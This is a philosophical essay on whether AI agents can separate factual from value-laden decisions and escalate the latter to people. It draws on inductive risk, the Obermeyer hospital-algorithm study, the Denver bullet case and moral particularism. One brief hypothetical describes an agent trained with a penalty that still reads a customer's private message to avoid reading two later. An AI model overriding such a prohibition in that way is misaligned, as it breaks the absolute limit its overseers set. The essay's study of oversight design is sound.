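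AI agents are the hardest case for Jeffrey's view, because someone has to decide what to do with each probability. An agent asked to tidy a server could report, for each of ten thousand files, how likely it is that nobody needs the file, but its user would then have to decide which ones to delete. If the agent deletes the files itself, it has decided that the probabilities were high enough to justify deleting them.

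Isaac Levi held that scientists do accept hypotheses, but he tried to keep acceptance value-free by distinguishing accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it for some purpose. His *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (1962) tentatively concludes that modern statistics is compatible with this view. Robert Audi's *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (1982) sets out the rest of the defence. A scientist needs some minimum probability for accepting a hypothesis, but that minimum can come from the canons of inference, the standards of good reasoning that scientists commit to, and need not reflect anyone's ethical views. The scientist need make no further value judgement after committing to those standards. Audi agrees that nobody had shown that the standard must be a moral one. In his version of the drug example, a scientist accepts that the drug isn't toxic but, as a responsible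 person, refuses to support its general use until there is more evidence.

This defence could work for an AI system that reviews research papers and reports which findings meet the usual standards of their field. It doesn't work for the fraud software, because stopping a payment is an action. If the insurer borrowed a scientific-sounding standard and stopped a claim only when the probability of fraud exceeded 0.95, then by the formula above it would be treating a false alarm as nineteen times as bad as a miss. The insurer might believe that, but its reason would have to come from outside the canons of inference.

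### Choosing what to predict

All of these replies assume that the system estimates the right quantity. A study of American hospital software shows how much can depend on which quantity is chosen. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial product that selected patients for a programme of extra care by predicting how much each patient's treatment would cost in the following year. Race was not among its inputs. The researchers compared the product's scores with how ill the patients were, using records from 2013 to 2015 at a large teaching hospital for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White.

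The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but among patients with the same score, the Black patients were sicker. Anyone above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and at that level Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients. The gap arose because the scores were based on cost. Black patients received less care, so they cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers calculated that closing the gap in illness between patients with the same score would raise the Black share of the automatically selected patients from 17.7 per cent to 46.5 per cent.

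They then trained new models on the same data to predict different things. In the model that predicted total cost, 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group was Black, compared with 26.7 per cent in the model that predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The data can show how accurately a model predicts each quantity, but not which quantity should be used to decide who gets a nurse's attention.

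If the hospital had clearly set out to help its sickest patients, then using cost to measure sickness was an ordinary mistake that had little to do with values, and better statistics would have exposed it. But "high-risk patients" can mean those likely to be expensive or those likely to be ill, and an engineer who picks a target for the model chooses between these aims, perhaps without noticing. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, distinguish normative uncertainty, where a system could learn what people want, from normative indeterminacy, where there is no prior standard or consensus to learn from. More patient records would help only with normative uncertainty.

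The hospital also had doctors review patients above the 55th percentile. They considered whether each would benefit from the programme, but corrected only a small part of the disparity. The results cover one product and use data more than ten years old. Its manufacturer later worked with the researchers on a version that removed 84 per cent of the bias. The underlying problem isn't specific to that product, because people have to choose what any predictive system predicts.

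Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, explain why a person who reviews single cases is badly placed to deal with such choices. They consider an employment service that uses software to recommend training for jobseekers. Managers choose the algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ that gives the highest value of

$$F(\mathcal{A}) = g(\mathcal{A}) + \sum_m w_m\,\rho_m(\mathcal{A}),$$

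where $g$ is the main objective, each $\rho_m$ is a statistic about society, such as the change in unemployment among women, and each weight $w_m$ expresses how much that statistic matters. The value judgements are in the weights. A caseworker then reviews the recommendations one jobseeker at a time, often without knowing the weights, and can undo them through a series of individually sensible corrections. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that managers who ignore this can end up choosing the wrong algorithm, even if caseworkers may change only a limited share of the recommendations.

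### If every decision is value-laden

This argument may seem to make every decision value-laden, because an agent is never quite certain of anything, and every step it takes involves judging that the evidence was good enough. If every decision is value-laden, the label can't be used to sort them, and the agent would have to escalate all of its decisions or none.

For practical purposes, a decision is value-laden when values that people actually dispute would change it, and many of an agent's decisions won't meet that condition. In the fraud formula, suppose that reasonable people at the insurer disagree about the ratio of the two costs, but all of them put it between one to four and four to one. Their thresholds then lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A claim that scores 0.05 gets paid whichever of them is right, and a claim that scores 0.95 gets stopped. Somebody's values still lie behind both outcomes,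 as Rudner would insist, but nobody in the dispute holds values that would change them. The bicycle claim scores 0.5, so its outcome depends on whose ratio is used.

This test still requires a value judgement, because someone has to decide which ratios are reasonable. It also works only if the system estimates the right thing. A very ill patient who seldom sees a doctor could have a predicted cost far below any disputed threshold, so no reviewer would see her case. The test also doesn't determine whether a doubtful claim is worth a person's time, so that requires an escalation rule.

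In *The new demarcation problem*, Holman and Wilholt (2022) report a general consensus among philosophers of science that values necessarily play a role in core areas of scientific inquiry. They propose asking which influences of values are legitimate instead of whether science should be value-free. In the abstract of a talk on the subject, Holman distinguishes managing risk in light of values, which is unavoidable, from distorting the research process. By that distinction, an insurer that stops claims at a threshold of 0.2 because it fears fraud is managing risk, while a manager who relabels old claims to make the software look more accurate is distorting the process.

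A value judgement can be legitimate and still need review. Distortion should be corrected without consulting the public, but the people whose claims are delayed by a threshold of 0.2 may deserve a say in it, even if it is a legitimate choice. *Demarcation Problems Old and New*, a conference abstract, connects the new demarcation problem to the proper role of science in a liberal democracy, and describes rejecting science that rests on values one doesn't share as a rational response. By the same reasoning, a customer who distrusts the fraud score may understand the evidence but care less about the insurer's losses than the insurer does.

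The number of people a choice affects also matters. One threshold might govern a hundred thousand claims a year, so an hour spent discussing the threshold, or which old claims to label as fraud, will do more than an hour spent on a handful of individual claims. Only the discussion of labels could reveal that the software learned from claims that were only suspected of being fraudulent. The choices most worth human review were therefore often made months before the agent started work. The routing proposal would miss them, because an agent can't stop and ask before it is running.

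It may not be possible to specify these choices in advance. *No One Solution to the "New Demarcation Problem"* (2022) reviews fifty years of environmental and health policy and finds that the problem of identifying illegitimate values took several very different forms, so a single set of criteria fixed beforehand may not be the best way to solve it. The same doubt applies to escalation rules. An insurer that had settled its range of acceptable ratios for stolen bicycles would have to reconsider it for burst pipes, and a hospital could learn very little from either case.

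## Splitting one decision into a factual part and a value part

The insurer's decision to stop a claim combined a probability from the software with a ratio of costs from the board. That suggests a better version of the routing proposal, in which an organisation divides each mixed decision into a factual part and a value part instead of sorting whole decisions into two groups. Experts or machines would estimate what each option leads to, and people would judge how good or bad those results are. Thick concepts and inductive risk are weaker objections to this version, because it assumes that most decisions are mixed.

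### Probabilities and utilities

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, already keeps the two ingredients apart. Beliefs enter as probabilities and values enter as utilities, which are numbers for how much someone wants each outcome. The expected utility of an option $a$ is

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,U(o),$$

where $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability that $a$ leads to outcome $o$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The theory recommends the option with the highest total. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions of consistency chooses as if they had one set of probabilities and one scale of utilities.

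Suppose the coding agent has to decide how long to keep the log of failed payments, with its home addresses. A longer log makes it easier to trace faults but gives thieves more time to steal it. The agent estimates these probabilities:

| Keep the log for | Nobody can trace a payment fault | The log leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| 7 days | 0.20 | 0.001 |

Let an untraced fault count as 1 unit of harm and a leak as $k$ units. The expected harm is then $0.05 + 0.016k$ for ninety days and $0.20 + 0.001k$ for seven, and the two are equal when $k = 10$. A manager who thinks a leak is five times as bad as an untraced fault should keep the log for ninety days (0.13 against 0.205), while one who thinks it is twenty times as bad should keep it for seven (0.22 against 0.37).

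If the managers accept the table, they disagree only about $k$, and they don't need its exact value, just whether it is above or below ten. So instead of asking a vague question about retention, the agent can ask whether a leak of home addresses is more than ten times as bad as a payment fault that nobody can trace. If a security engineer finds that the ninety-day log is nearly twice as likely to leak as estimated, at 0.031, the break-even ratio falls to five without anyone's values changing. Jeffrey recommended the same division of labour to scientists, and it has the same weak point here.

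In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a group that pools its members' beliefs separately from their values will sometimes overrule a unanimous choice, unless one member dictates. Suppose two business partners both want to launch a feature. Anna is 90 per cent sure it will succeed, and assigns a utility of 2 to success and −16 to failure. Ben is only 10 per cent sure, but assigns 10 to success and −1 to failure. Each expects a small gain, 0.2 for Anna and 0.1 for Ben. If the firm averages their probabilities and then their utilities, it gets an even chance of 6 or −8.5, which is an expected loss of 1.25, so it cancels a launch that both partners wanted.

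The theorem is less of a problem when different people supply the factual beliefs and the values. A city council that leaves the facts to experts has to trust them, but it isn't pooling its own members' beliefs, so it can't object that the procedure ignored those beliefs.

### The Denver police bullets

The best-known trial of the split concerned the Denver Police Department's choice of bullets. In 1974 the department wanted to replace its round-nosed bullets, which it said too often failed to stop a person from firing back. Its chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which he said would flatten on impact, stop people more reliably, penetrate less and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused worse injuries. Public hearings followed, and both sides appealed to ballistics experts.

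Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, and Leonard Adelman described in 1976 how they had intervened. They thought policy makers were arguing about ballistics, for which they had no training, while ballistics experts were in effect recommending policy. Both groups argued for or against particular bullets, without separating the question of what a police bullet should do from the question of what a given bullet does.

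Hammond and Adelman first worked out from the policy makers which properties of a bullet mattered to them. There were three: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders. The policy makers then judged hypothetical bullets, which showed how much weight each of them gave to each property. Ballistics experts separately rated real bullets on the same three dimensions. The researchers combined the two sets of judgements into a score for each bullet $b$, which one can write as

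$$S(b) = w_E\,E(b) - w_I\,I(b) - w_T\,T(b),$$

where $E$, $I$ and $T$ are the experts' ratings for effectiveness, injury and threat to bystanders, and the weights $w$ stand for values.

The policy makers were supposed to supply the weights, but they could not agree on them, according to the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who retold the study in 1979. Hammond and Adelman suggested making all three equal. The bullet that scored highest with equal weights was better at stopping people than the department's standard bullet, and less likely to injure them seriously or to threaten bystanders. The police and the city council accepted it, and the department put it into use.

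Hammond continued to defend the approach. In *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge: Separating Truth from Justice*, Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992) blame the poor use of science in social policy partly on neglect of existing methods for coping with uncertain scientific judgements.

### Why the Denver study worked

The winning bullet beat the old one on all three dimensions, so any positive weights would have favoured the change. The council could therefore approve it without settling its disagreement about values. The weights mattered only for choosing among the new candidates.

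The success seems due mostly to the fact that a bullet can stop people better without injuring them more. Both sides had argued at the hearings as if it couldn't. The experts' ratings showed that stopping a person from firing back depends largely on the width of the entry wound, while serious injury and danger to bystanders depend largely on how deeply the bullet penetrates, and a wound can be wide and shallow. If stopping power and injury had risen and fallen together, the council would have had to trade officers' safety against everyone else's, and equal weights would have been much harder to defend.

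Equal weights weren't neutral either. The experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so the score nearly counted penetration twice. Stopping effectiveness got a third of the weight, and the two correlated properties got the other two-thirds. The choice of how many dimensions to use therefore affects the weights. If Hammond and Adelman had merged injury and harm to bystanders into one dimension, equal weights would have given half to that dimension and half to stopping effectiveness.

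The policy makers chose the dimensions, as the method requires, but they chose them for a dispute about which bullet to buy. None of the three covers when officers may fire, which probably affects the number of people shot more than the shape of the bullet does. A resident who thought Denver's police shot too readily could not have expressed that view through any choice of weights.

This is also a single case, reported by the people who ran it. The parties accepted the bullet and stopped fighting over it, which is an achievement, but their acceptance doesn't show that fewer bystanders were hurt.

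Laboratory experiments give some independent support for using explicit weights. In studies that the psychologist Berndt Brehmer reviewed in 1976, pairs of people who had learned conflicting ways of judging the same evidence had to reach joint answers. Over repeated trials their ways of judging became more alike, but they kept disagreeing, mostly because each person applied the new way inconsistently. A formula applies the same weights every time, so it would at least remove disagreements caused by inconsistency.

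### Risk assessment and risk management

American regulators adopted a similar division for dangerous substances. In the 1970s, federal agencies fought repeatedly over suspected carcinogens, and critics accused them of bending the science to fit the policy they wanted. Congress asked for a study, and in 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. Its committee told agencies to distinguish clearly between estimating how likely a substance is to harm people and how badly (risk assessment) and deciding what to do about it given costs, politics and available technology (risk management).

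The 1983 committee opposed moving the assessors into a separate organisation. It also identified dozens of points in an assessment where scientists must choose an assumption that the evidence doesn't settle, such as how to infer the danger of a low dose from experiments with high doses. It called these choices "risk assessment policy" and wanted agencies to write them down in advance as guidelines. So the factual half of the American system included acknowledged policy judgements from the start.

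By the 1990s the main complaint was that agencies' assessments were technically respectable but failed to settle disputes, often because they didn't answer the questions of the people living with the risk. In the 1983 scheme, assessors finished by summarising their results for the manager, a step called risk characterisation. A new committee argued in its 1996 report, *Understanding Risk*, that a better summary could not fix an analysis that addressed the wrong question. It recommended involving the affected parties from the point when an agency first defines the problem, and then alternating between analysis and deliberation, so that discussion shapes what the scientists measure and their findings inform the next discussion.

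Coal mining shows why the choice of measure can't be left until the end of the decision process. Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson pointed out that between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell sharply in American coal mines, while accidental deaths per miner rose slightly. Both figures are correct. A manager who receives only the first will believe that the problem is shrinking, however much she values miners' lives.

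The 1996 report kept the analysis and did not ask the public to decide questions of toxicology. It also accepted that routine decisions don't need an elaborate process. But it rejected the idea that values can be considered just once, after the experts have finished. The Denver study fits this report better than the earlier one, because Hammond and Adelman consulted the policy makers before anyone rated the bullets.

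### Settling value conflicts before deployment

Robots often have to act before anyone could answer a question, so their designers can't leave the value judgements until last. Some researchers therefore collect those judgements in advance. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, work through the case of a care robot whose user refuses her medicine. Respect for her autonomy is a reason not to give it, while preventing harm is a reason to give it.

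They map the decision on a "decision ladder", a diagram from the study of human performance. The robot climbs it by noticing the alarm, reminding the user and registering the refusal. At the top, where someone has to weigh the conflicting goals, Townsend and colleagues put human stakeholders, such as doctors, carers and patients, who settle the priority beforehand. They are to reason as if they didn't know what place in society they would occupy, a device borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls. The robot then descends by carrying out their choice through rules of the form "when A then B unless C":

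- If the medicine is critical and urgent, the robot gives it and calls for support at once.
- If it is critical but less urgent, the robot has two hours to do so.
- If it isn't critical, the robot respects the refusal and counts it, and calls for support after ten refusals.

These rules are easy to inspect, and a patient's family could object to the number ten. But the rules depend heavily on the word "critical", which the software treats as a true-or-false fact. That is reasonable for the paper's own examples, insulin and vitamin tablets. An antidepressant falls between them, and classifying it means deciding how much deterioration is bad enough to override a refusal.

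Even writing the rules as code can change the value judgement. In the English version, a critical medicine of moderate or low urgency can wait two hours. The code allows the delay only when urgency is below medium, so the robot would have to give a medicine of medium urgency within a minute. This is probably a slip, but a clinician who approved the English rule would not have approved this behaviour.

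Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that anyone has thought of every exception. They also warn that always ranking harm above autonomy will give the wrong result when the harm is trivial and the intrusion on autonomy is serious. They had not yet collected any stakeholders' views, so the rules illustrate a format but haven't been through the process meant to justify them.

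They also cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, whose argument bears on the Denver formula. Kagan denied that morally relevant factors make separate contributions that can simply be added together. For example, a user's refusal to take a tablet counts for a great deal when she knows what it is, but much less when she is delirious and believes it is poison, so no single weight for "refusal" is right in both cases. This doesn't refute expected utility, which allows a separate utility for every complete outcome. But ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 complete outcomes, and weights were attractive because people would have to supply only ten numbers.

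A vehicle in traffic has even less time to consult a person. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a post by the researchers behind the design, proposes extending the specification of the roads and weather in which a vehicle may drive itself to also cover which values take priority in which context and when the vehicle must hand over the decision. For example, safety might always come before comfort, while punctuality might come before saving fuel on the way to a meeting but after it on a leisure trip. Where neither of two values has priority, the vehicle could make its own trade-off based on the context or refer the decision to the passenger or the fleet's managers. The researchers want designers to collect scenarios in which values conflict during development and use them to find gaps in the priorities, but they report no trial of the method.

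The car can let a passenger choose between punctuality and fuel, because the passenger has several minutes to answer. There is no time for that in the AIhub post's opening example, in which a dog runs into the road and the car can hit it, swerve towards an oncoming car or steer into the roadside barrier. The example also shows how easily a factual assumption can enter the value part of a decision. The post describes both swerves as risking only material damage, which makes sparing the dog look like the humane choice. If swerving towards the other car has even a small chance of killing someone in it, most people would choose differently, with the same values.

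### The technical and normative halves of alignment

Researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act according to human values, divide their field in the same way. The normative problem is deciding which values a system should follow, and the technical problem is making the system follow them. If the two problems were independent, engineers could build a general method for instilling values while philosophers and the public debated which values to instil.

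The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the technical and value parts constrain each other. The methods that engineers use affect which values they can instil. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, which suits moral theories that rank outcomes by how much good they contain better than it suits theories of rights. Suppose a company believes that its agent must never read customers' private messages. If the engineers express this as a penalty of 100 points per message, the agent will read one message whenever that prevents it from having to read two later. The penalty fails to capture the absolute prohibition the company wanted, but reinforcement learning accommodates penalties more easily.

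McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, come to a similar view after reviewing 172 articles from the literature up to November 2023. They call the split convenient for narrowing a paper's scope, but say it obscures how the two sides interact. Philosophers working alone may produce theories too abstract to implement, and computer scientists working alone may implement a theory wrongly. The literature they reviewed also concentrated on the technical side, especially learning rewards, and seldom turned normative work into procedures people could follow. McKinlay and colleagues point out that choosing an ethical theory for a system is itself a value-laden decision, even when engineers make it implicitly.

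The split is still useful. An engineer who finds a way to stop agents from deleting files without permission has helped people with very different values. But the split causes problems when technical experts decide how people may express their values before consulting them. The Denver resident who wanted the police to shoot less could give weights for the formula, but had no way to include that opinion in it.

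### Splitting the coding agent's decisions

The split works best when there are few options, people already know which dimensions matter, and somebody has time to find out how much weight people give each one. Denver had a limited set of bullets to compare, three dimensions to compare them on, experts who could measure what bullets do, and a public dispute important enough to justify months of work.

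Retention of the payment log comes fairly close to this. There are few sensible options, and once a team has decided how bad a leak is compared with an untraced fault, it can apply that ratio to many other logs. McKinlay and colleagues report that people are bad at putting their preferences into explicit statements or numbers. The break-even question makes this easier, because the team only has to say whether a leak is more than ten times as bad as an untraced fault, not exactly how bad it is.

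The probabilities are less certain, because no one has tested them by experiment. If the agent can say only that keeping the log for the longer period adds between 0.005 and 0.03 to the chance of a leak, the break-even ratio could be anywhere from 30 down to 5. The two managers, whose ratios are 5 and 20, then can't tell whether they disagree about what to do.

Support for screen readers fits the format less well. The agent would first have to ask whether accessibility is a requirement or something to weigh against hours of work. If the team thinks blind customers are entitled to use the new screen, it is a mistake to ask how many hours of work it is worth to let one more of them use it. A system built to collect weights will tend to skip the question of whether accessibility is a requirement.

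If the agent makes two hundred small choices in writing the feature, and eliciting weights takes ten minutes each time, the developer will spend more than thirty-three hours answering questions about work that she delegated to save time. Reusing weights reduces this time as long as the dimensions stay the same, but they may not. For example, an employee of the company might look up a former partner's address in the log, and an analysis that compares faults with leaks to outsiders would not cover this risk. The agent should therefore list the dimensions it compared as well as its recommendation, since a reviewer who sees only "ninety days" can't tell that the analysis left out the company's own staff.

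## Whether value judgements can be picked out by rules

The comparison of faults with leaks left out the employee who looks up a former partner's address, because whoever drew it up hadn't thought of him. An escalation rule can fail in the same way, because someone has to write it before the agent starts work and it has to cover decisions that nobody has faced yet. Some philosophers deny that rules written in advance can ever settle what is right. If rules can't pick out the moral questions either, the recognition claim is doubtful, because the agent won't be able to identify when to stop for human review.

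### Aristotle, McDowell and Dancy

Aristotle thought that a general law can fail to fit a particular case, and that for some matters nobody can lay down a law at all. A library rule that fines every late return, for example, would apply to a borrower who spent the month in hospital, but a fair librarian would waive the fine. *The Nicomachean Ethics* compares correcting a law in this way to measuring with a strip of lead, as builders did on the island of Lesbos, because lead bends to the shape of the stone. Aristotle called the ability to judge well what to do practical wisdom, and thought that it takes experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) cites his remarks that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part" and that judgement "depends on perception", though scholars disagree about whether he rejected moral principles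 altogether.

John McDowell took up Aristotle's view. His *Virtue and Reason* (1979) describes a kind person as reliably sensitive to what situations require. Kindness usually means attending to people's feelings, but sometimes an action will upset one person and what matters is that another has a right to it. A kind person must recognize such cases, and the rule "avoid upsetting people" would get them wrong. McDowell thinks that however subtle our code was, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike us as wrong. This is uncodifiability, the claim that no finite set of rules yields the right moral verdict in every case.

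McDowell rejects the obvious reply that anyone who judges consistently must be following some rule, even if they can't state it. *Can Machines Act Ethically?* (Ball, Helliwell and Rossi, 2025), a chapter on Wittgenstein and machine ethics, presents this view as both the natural assumption about rational action and a deep-rooted prejudice. McDowell uses an example of Wittgenstein's, in which a man told to keep adding 2 gets everything right up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and won't admit to a mistake. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits "add 2", but it also fits "add 2 as far as 1000, then add 4", so his correct answers never showed that he was following the rule we had in mind. McDowell concludes that when people do go on in the same way, they rely on a shared sense of what counts as the same. If even arithmetic relies on this, moral judgement is no less rational for relying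 on it too.

Wittgenstein's example removes an objection to the claim that morality can't be codified, but it doesn't support that claim. Arithmetic also depends on shared understanding, yet we can write down the rule for adding 2 and build machines that apply it. Evidence for the claim has to come from the exceptions that people keep finding to moral codes.

Jonathan Dancy offers an explanation of why there are so many. He is the leading proponent of particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on principles. *Moral Particularism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason for the opposite. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red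 things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy thinks reasons for action behave similarly. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but counts in its favour for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life. Wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that is no reason to do it.

### The argument against sorting in advance

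McDowell and Dancy wrote about people, but their views provide an argument against any rule for sorting a machine's decisions. The argument relies on moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation.

1. Uncodifiability: no finite set of rules yields the right verdict in every case.
2. Shared sensitivity: seeing that a value is at stake takes the same sensitivity as reaching the verdict.
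3. No complete rule: so no rule written in advance finds all the value-laden decisions.

Uncodifiability alone wouldn't show that rules can't pick out value judgements, because it concerns the right answers, and an escalation rule only has to identify the questions. Even if a hospital can't write a code that determines when to withdraw treatment, it can easily write a rule that a person must decide each time. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about shared sensitivity, which is supposed to show that rules can't identify the questions either.

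### Whether a finite set of rules could yield the verdicts

In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross published a list of what he called prima facie duties, which include keeping promises, showing gratitude, acting justly and not causing harm. Each duty always counts in favour of an action that fulfils it, but a weightier duty can override it. Ross didn't think it useful to look for exceptionless rules about which duty takes priority, so he would probably have accepted uncodifiability. Yet his list would suit an agent that only has to notice moral questions. The agent could stop whenever a choice might break a promise or harm someone, and leave the weighing to a person. If Ross was right, rules can identify the considerations behind a moral verdict even though they can't settle the verdict, so the argument fails at its second premise.

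Dancy also rejects Ross's list of duties. He argues that if I promise not to keep my next three promises, that hardly seems to give me a reason to break them. A defender of Ross can add conditions, so that a promise counts only if the promised act isn't immoral and nobody forced me to make the promise, but Dancy sees no obvious point at which the conditions would stop.

It is tempting to think that holism proves uncodifiability. Garrett Cullity, in his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), points out that the two are logically independent, and that philosophers have held each without the other. An example from Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, the most thorough defenders of principles, shows how holism could be true of a morality with very few rules. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Principled Ethics*, a review of their book by Daniel Star, quotes the example,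 which amounts to this:

- Pleasure is a reason for an action if and only if the pleasure isn't sadistic.
- Pain is always a reason against an action.
- The right action is the one with the best balance of pleasure that counts over pain.

In this theory, pleasure is a reason in some cases and not in others, as holism requires, and the theory can be stated in three sentences. McKeever and Ridge don't believe the theory, but their argument depends only on its structure.

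Star doubts that the theory is holist in any interesting way, because the claim that non-sadistic pleasure always counts gives the same verdicts. He suggests that particularists should define holism more strictly, so that it requires there to be no end to the features that might matter. Cullity gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Enjoyment can also be bad when it comes from other forms of malice, or from watching harm without wishing anyone ill. The only succinct way to cover the exceptions may be to say that enjoyment counts when it is innocuous. "Innocuous" is an evaluative word, so a machine applying this rule would need the judgement that the rule was meant to replace.

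McKeever and Ridge argue that the number of exceptions is limited. Some people judge reliably even in unfamiliar situations, and it is hard to see how they could if an unlimited number of features could each cancel a reason, in no regular way. McKeever and Ridge conclude in *Principled Ethics* that if moral knowledge and practical wisdom are possible, we can codify all of morality in a manageable set of principles, though we don't have the set yet. Critics answer that people acquire much of their knowledge in other areas without principles, and that a wise person may fail when circumstances are strange enough. *Should Generalism Be Our Regulative Ideal?* (2015) objects that the argument rests on assumptions too controversial to support its conclusion.

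In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that competent users of the words "right" and "wrong" must have picked up some pattern in the facts. They describe someone who hears that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. She decides it was right when she learns that breaking the promise saved a life, then returns to her first judgement when she learns that many more people died as a result. Other people's verdicts change with the facts in much the same way, although everyone learned the words from a limited number of examples. They reason that this learning would have been impossible if right actions had nothing in common apart from being right.

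McDowell considered a similar thought in 1979. He agrees that it is remarkable that pupils can handle new cases correctly after seeing only a few examples. But he thinks a hidden formula would make this no less remarkable, because the pupils would have to guess the formula from the same examples. This is a fair answer to the claim that speakers must know a formula, but it works less well against the claim that a pattern exists, since a pattern could exist even if it took a million words to describe. Grammar, for example, has rules, even though native speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical long before they can explain why.

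Uncodifiability remains unproven, and the argument from learning gives some reason to doubt it. But a person writing an escalation rule can't use a pattern that nobody can state or principles that nobody has found. McKeever and Ridge deny that moral principles work as algorithms, procedures that give correct answers when followed mechanically, and expect that people will always need judgement to apply the principles. Star thinks they give up on algorithms too quickly, since a procedure might work in many cases if it had "exit" clauses for the rest. The routing proposal is such a procedure, with the escalation rule as its exit clause.

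### Noticing a question and answering it

McDowell's account of a good person best supports the premise of shared sensitivity. He describes someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. How much she would enjoy the party might have moved her, but on his account she acts well because she sees her friend's trouble as the fact that matters. Once she sees this, she has little left to decide. Dancy similarly wrote that a virtuous person brings to a new situation only "a contentless ability to discern what matters where it matters". Nate Jackson's *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education* describes moral reasoning on Dancy's view as attunement to the salient features of a situation. If they are right, an organisation that lets a machine pick out which facts matter leaves little of the decision to people.

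But the woman in McDowell's example sees which fact should settle the matter. An escalation rule only has to detect that the choice raises a question of value at all, which is a much cruder task. An agent that manages her calendar could follow a rule to ask her before turning down a friend, without knowing how she ought to spend the evening.

People can often tell that a decision calls for a value judgement even when they don't know which judgement is right. A nurse may not know whether a son should be able to overrule his confused mother's refusal of treatment, and still know that she should call the ethics committee. McDowell's own description of hard cases assumes something similar. Two people argue about whether a joke was cruel until one of them runs out of arguments and says, "You simply aren't seeing it." Both of them know that cruelty is the issue.

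The premise of shared sensitivity is true of some cases. A moderator who reads "Good morning! 212 days" has no reason to pause until she realises that the writer is tormenting a bereaved father. She then sees both that the message raises a moral question and what the answer is. An agent without her understanding wouldn't escalate the message, because it wouldn't see anything doubtful in it. So the premise holds for cases like this one, where only someone who can already answer the moral question can notice it, but it fails for cases like the nurse's.

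A rule that can't pick out value judgements exactly can also catch them all by covering more than it needs to. The rule "escalate every decision" does this, so the argument's conclusion that no rule can find them all is false as it stands. The conclusion would have to be that no rule can find them all and still leave the machine a useful amount of work. Uncodifiability doesn't establish this, because even if no rule exactly fits a category, a simple rule may fit a larger category that contains it.

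In computer science, for example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Yet a timer that shuts down any program still running after an hour will stop every program that would have run for ever. It will also interrupt some that would have finished, which may be an acceptable nuisance.

The timer works because every endless program is still running after an hour and most useful programs aren't. A good escalation rule would need a similar test, one that all value-laden decisions meet and most technical ones don't. "Affects a person" might cover nearly all the value-laden ones, but almost everything a coding agent does affects some user slightly. "Uses personal data" would let the agent make far more decisions without review, but it would miss the choice about screen readers. It isn't obvious that any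 test meets both conditions, and how much unnecessary escalation an organisation can tolerate depends on how disruptive the interruptions are.

Dancy denies that a feature that mattered in one case must matter in the next, but he accepts that someone can reason, "this feature mattered there, and so it might well matter here", and take a closer look. An escalation rule can rely on this kind of generalisation, because it sends the decision to someone who can check whether the feature matters this time. Smoke alarms are similarly useful even though smoke above a toaster, unlike smoke in a bedroom, is usually not a good reason to believe that the house is on fire.

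### When relevance shifts with context

A particularist can answer that the list of features to check for is open-ended. If any feature can become relevant in the right context, a rule that checks for known features will miss the others. This answer is easier to assess if we distinguish the ways a feature's relevance can change.

Let $c(f,d)$ be the moral contribution that feature $f$ makes to decision $d$. It is positive if the feature counts in favour, negative if it counts against, and zero if the feature is irrelevant. A verdict depends on the sign and size of every contribution and on how they combine. A detector has an easier job. It has a list $L$ of features, and it escalates whenever at least one of them is present. If $F(d)$ is the set of features that $d$ has, the detector misses a decision only when

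$$c(f,d)\neq 0 \ \text{for some } f\in F(d), \quad\text{and}\quad L\cap F(d)=\varnothing .$$

The reversals that holism describes don't affect this condition. If "illegal" is on the list, the agent stops for both the protester and the thief, even though illegality counts in favour of one act and against the other. This reversal would make a rule for reaching verdicts fail, but it doesn't change the detector's output.

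A feature that usually matters sometimes doesn't. Deception normally counts against an action, for example, but in some games it is part of the fun. An agent that had to escalate all deception would ask permission each time it bluffed at poker. This would waste the reviewer's time, but it would not let any value judgement go unreviewed.

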